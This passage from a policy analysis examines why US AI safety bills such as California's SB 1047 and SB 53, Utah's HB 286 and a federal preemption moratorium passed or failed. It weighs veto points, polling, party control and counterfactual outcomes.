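Both houses of their state legislatures passed SB 1047 and HB 2094, and each bill would have become law if the governor had not vetoed it. The moratorium, by contrast, failed because a majority of senators voted to remove it, helped by a procedure that let them vote on it separately.

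Utah's House never voted on HB 286, Florida's House never voted on the AI Bill of Rights, and neither chamber of Congress voted on the defense bill clause, so nobody knows how those three votes would have gone. A majority for HB 286 is plausible because a committee backed it unanimously. The Senate's vote in July 2025 makes a majority for the defense clause less plausible, at least for a ban without federal rules.

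On the available evidence, a veto point clearly overrode majorities in only two cases. Both bills would have restrained developers, and one was not about frontier models. The 60-vote rule may have deterred preemption bills that a Senate majority would have supported, but no vote has shown that such a majority exists.

Polls showed very high support for SB 1047 and for each part of HB 286, yet neither became law. Galvin and Hacker argue that voters are rarely the main force behind updating a policy, because advocates have to persuade them of what would have happened if legislators had acted. The harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent is especially hard to campaign on, since voters cannot see a catastrophe that has not occurred. Public opinion may still have influenced details such as the promise to spare child safety laws from Trump's order. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) describes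 that promise as a compromise with his own voters and accuses the White House of breaking it in Utah.

Beliefs about what was possible may have kept some federal bills from being written. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI, found that industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable. One from Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". In the study's reading, the same logic led Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to conclude that Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. A senator who believes that has little reason to work on a strict bill, regardless of the filibuster rules.

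### SB 53 and Utah's HB 286

SB 53 and HB 286 come closest to a controlled comparison. HB 286 used SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A Democratic governor signed SB 53, while Republican House leaders never brought HB 286 to a vote.

Conservatives had few obvious reasons to dislike HB 286. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) argued that it created no new agency, did not micromanage technical design and gave trial lawyers no private right of action. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the bill's child protection duties also fell in an area that Trump's order seemed to exempt.

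The votes in Illinois suggest that Republican legislators were not united against frontier rules. In May 2026, three months after the White House attacked Utah's HB 286, the Illinois House unanimously passed a stricter bill. But Illinois Republicans were in the minority and the bill would have passed without them, so their support did the White House no harm. In Utah, Republicans controlled the schedule, and holding a floor vote would have meant openly defying a president of their own party.

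Other differences between the two bills also favored SB 53, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of party control. HB 286 was introduced 45 days before the session ended, so giving it "more time" meant defeating it. SB 53 had months, enough for legislators to add its main duties over the summer. Newsom had also promised to work on a new bill, and no Utah leader had made a similar promise. California has more leverage over developers, too. According to Roll Call, Newsom said in his 2024 veto message that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in the state. A company could more easily dismiss a Utah law as a nuisance. Newsom also signed SB 53 before Trump issued his order. A Republican legislature might have passed HB 286 a year earlier, before the White House began campaigning against individual state bills.

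### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

If Newsom had signed the bill, most of it would probably have taken effect in January 2025. The opinion article *Innovation Can't Win* called the veto "a narrow escape" for California and companies operating there. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a newsletter essay that uses SB 1047 as its template, predicted that a regulator of models would block or hinder many useful applications in the long run because of how the regulator would interact with existing political and economic interests.

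That prediction fits Wiener's first version better than the one Newsom received, which had no dedicated regulator and mostly allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. In its first two years, the bill would probably have led mainly to published protocols, audit preparations and incident reports. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have mattered most for a company less cautious than Anthropic was with Mythos. It is impossible to know how often the ban would have changed a decision, because developers would have judged the risk themselves before any court did.

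If Newsom had signed SB 1047, legislators seem at least as likely to have softened it in 2025 as to have left it intact. Newsom could have pressed them to soften it, as Polis did with Colorado's 2024 law. SB 1047 would have applied to far fewer businesses than Colorado's law, so fewer companies would have lobbied for repeal, but those few were among the richest in California.

Even a softened SB 1047 would have given other states a stricter starting point. If California had already banned dangerous releases, Hochul would have had a weaker argument that New York's ban was unworkable. But developers might have fought harder in New York and Illinois to stop a strict rule from spreading.

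The largest effect might have been in Congress. If SB 1047 had become law, it would have given Cruz a stronger example than a vetoed bill did, and the industry a more urgent reason to lobby. The five-year moratorium came so close to surviving that a small change in senators' views could have saved it.
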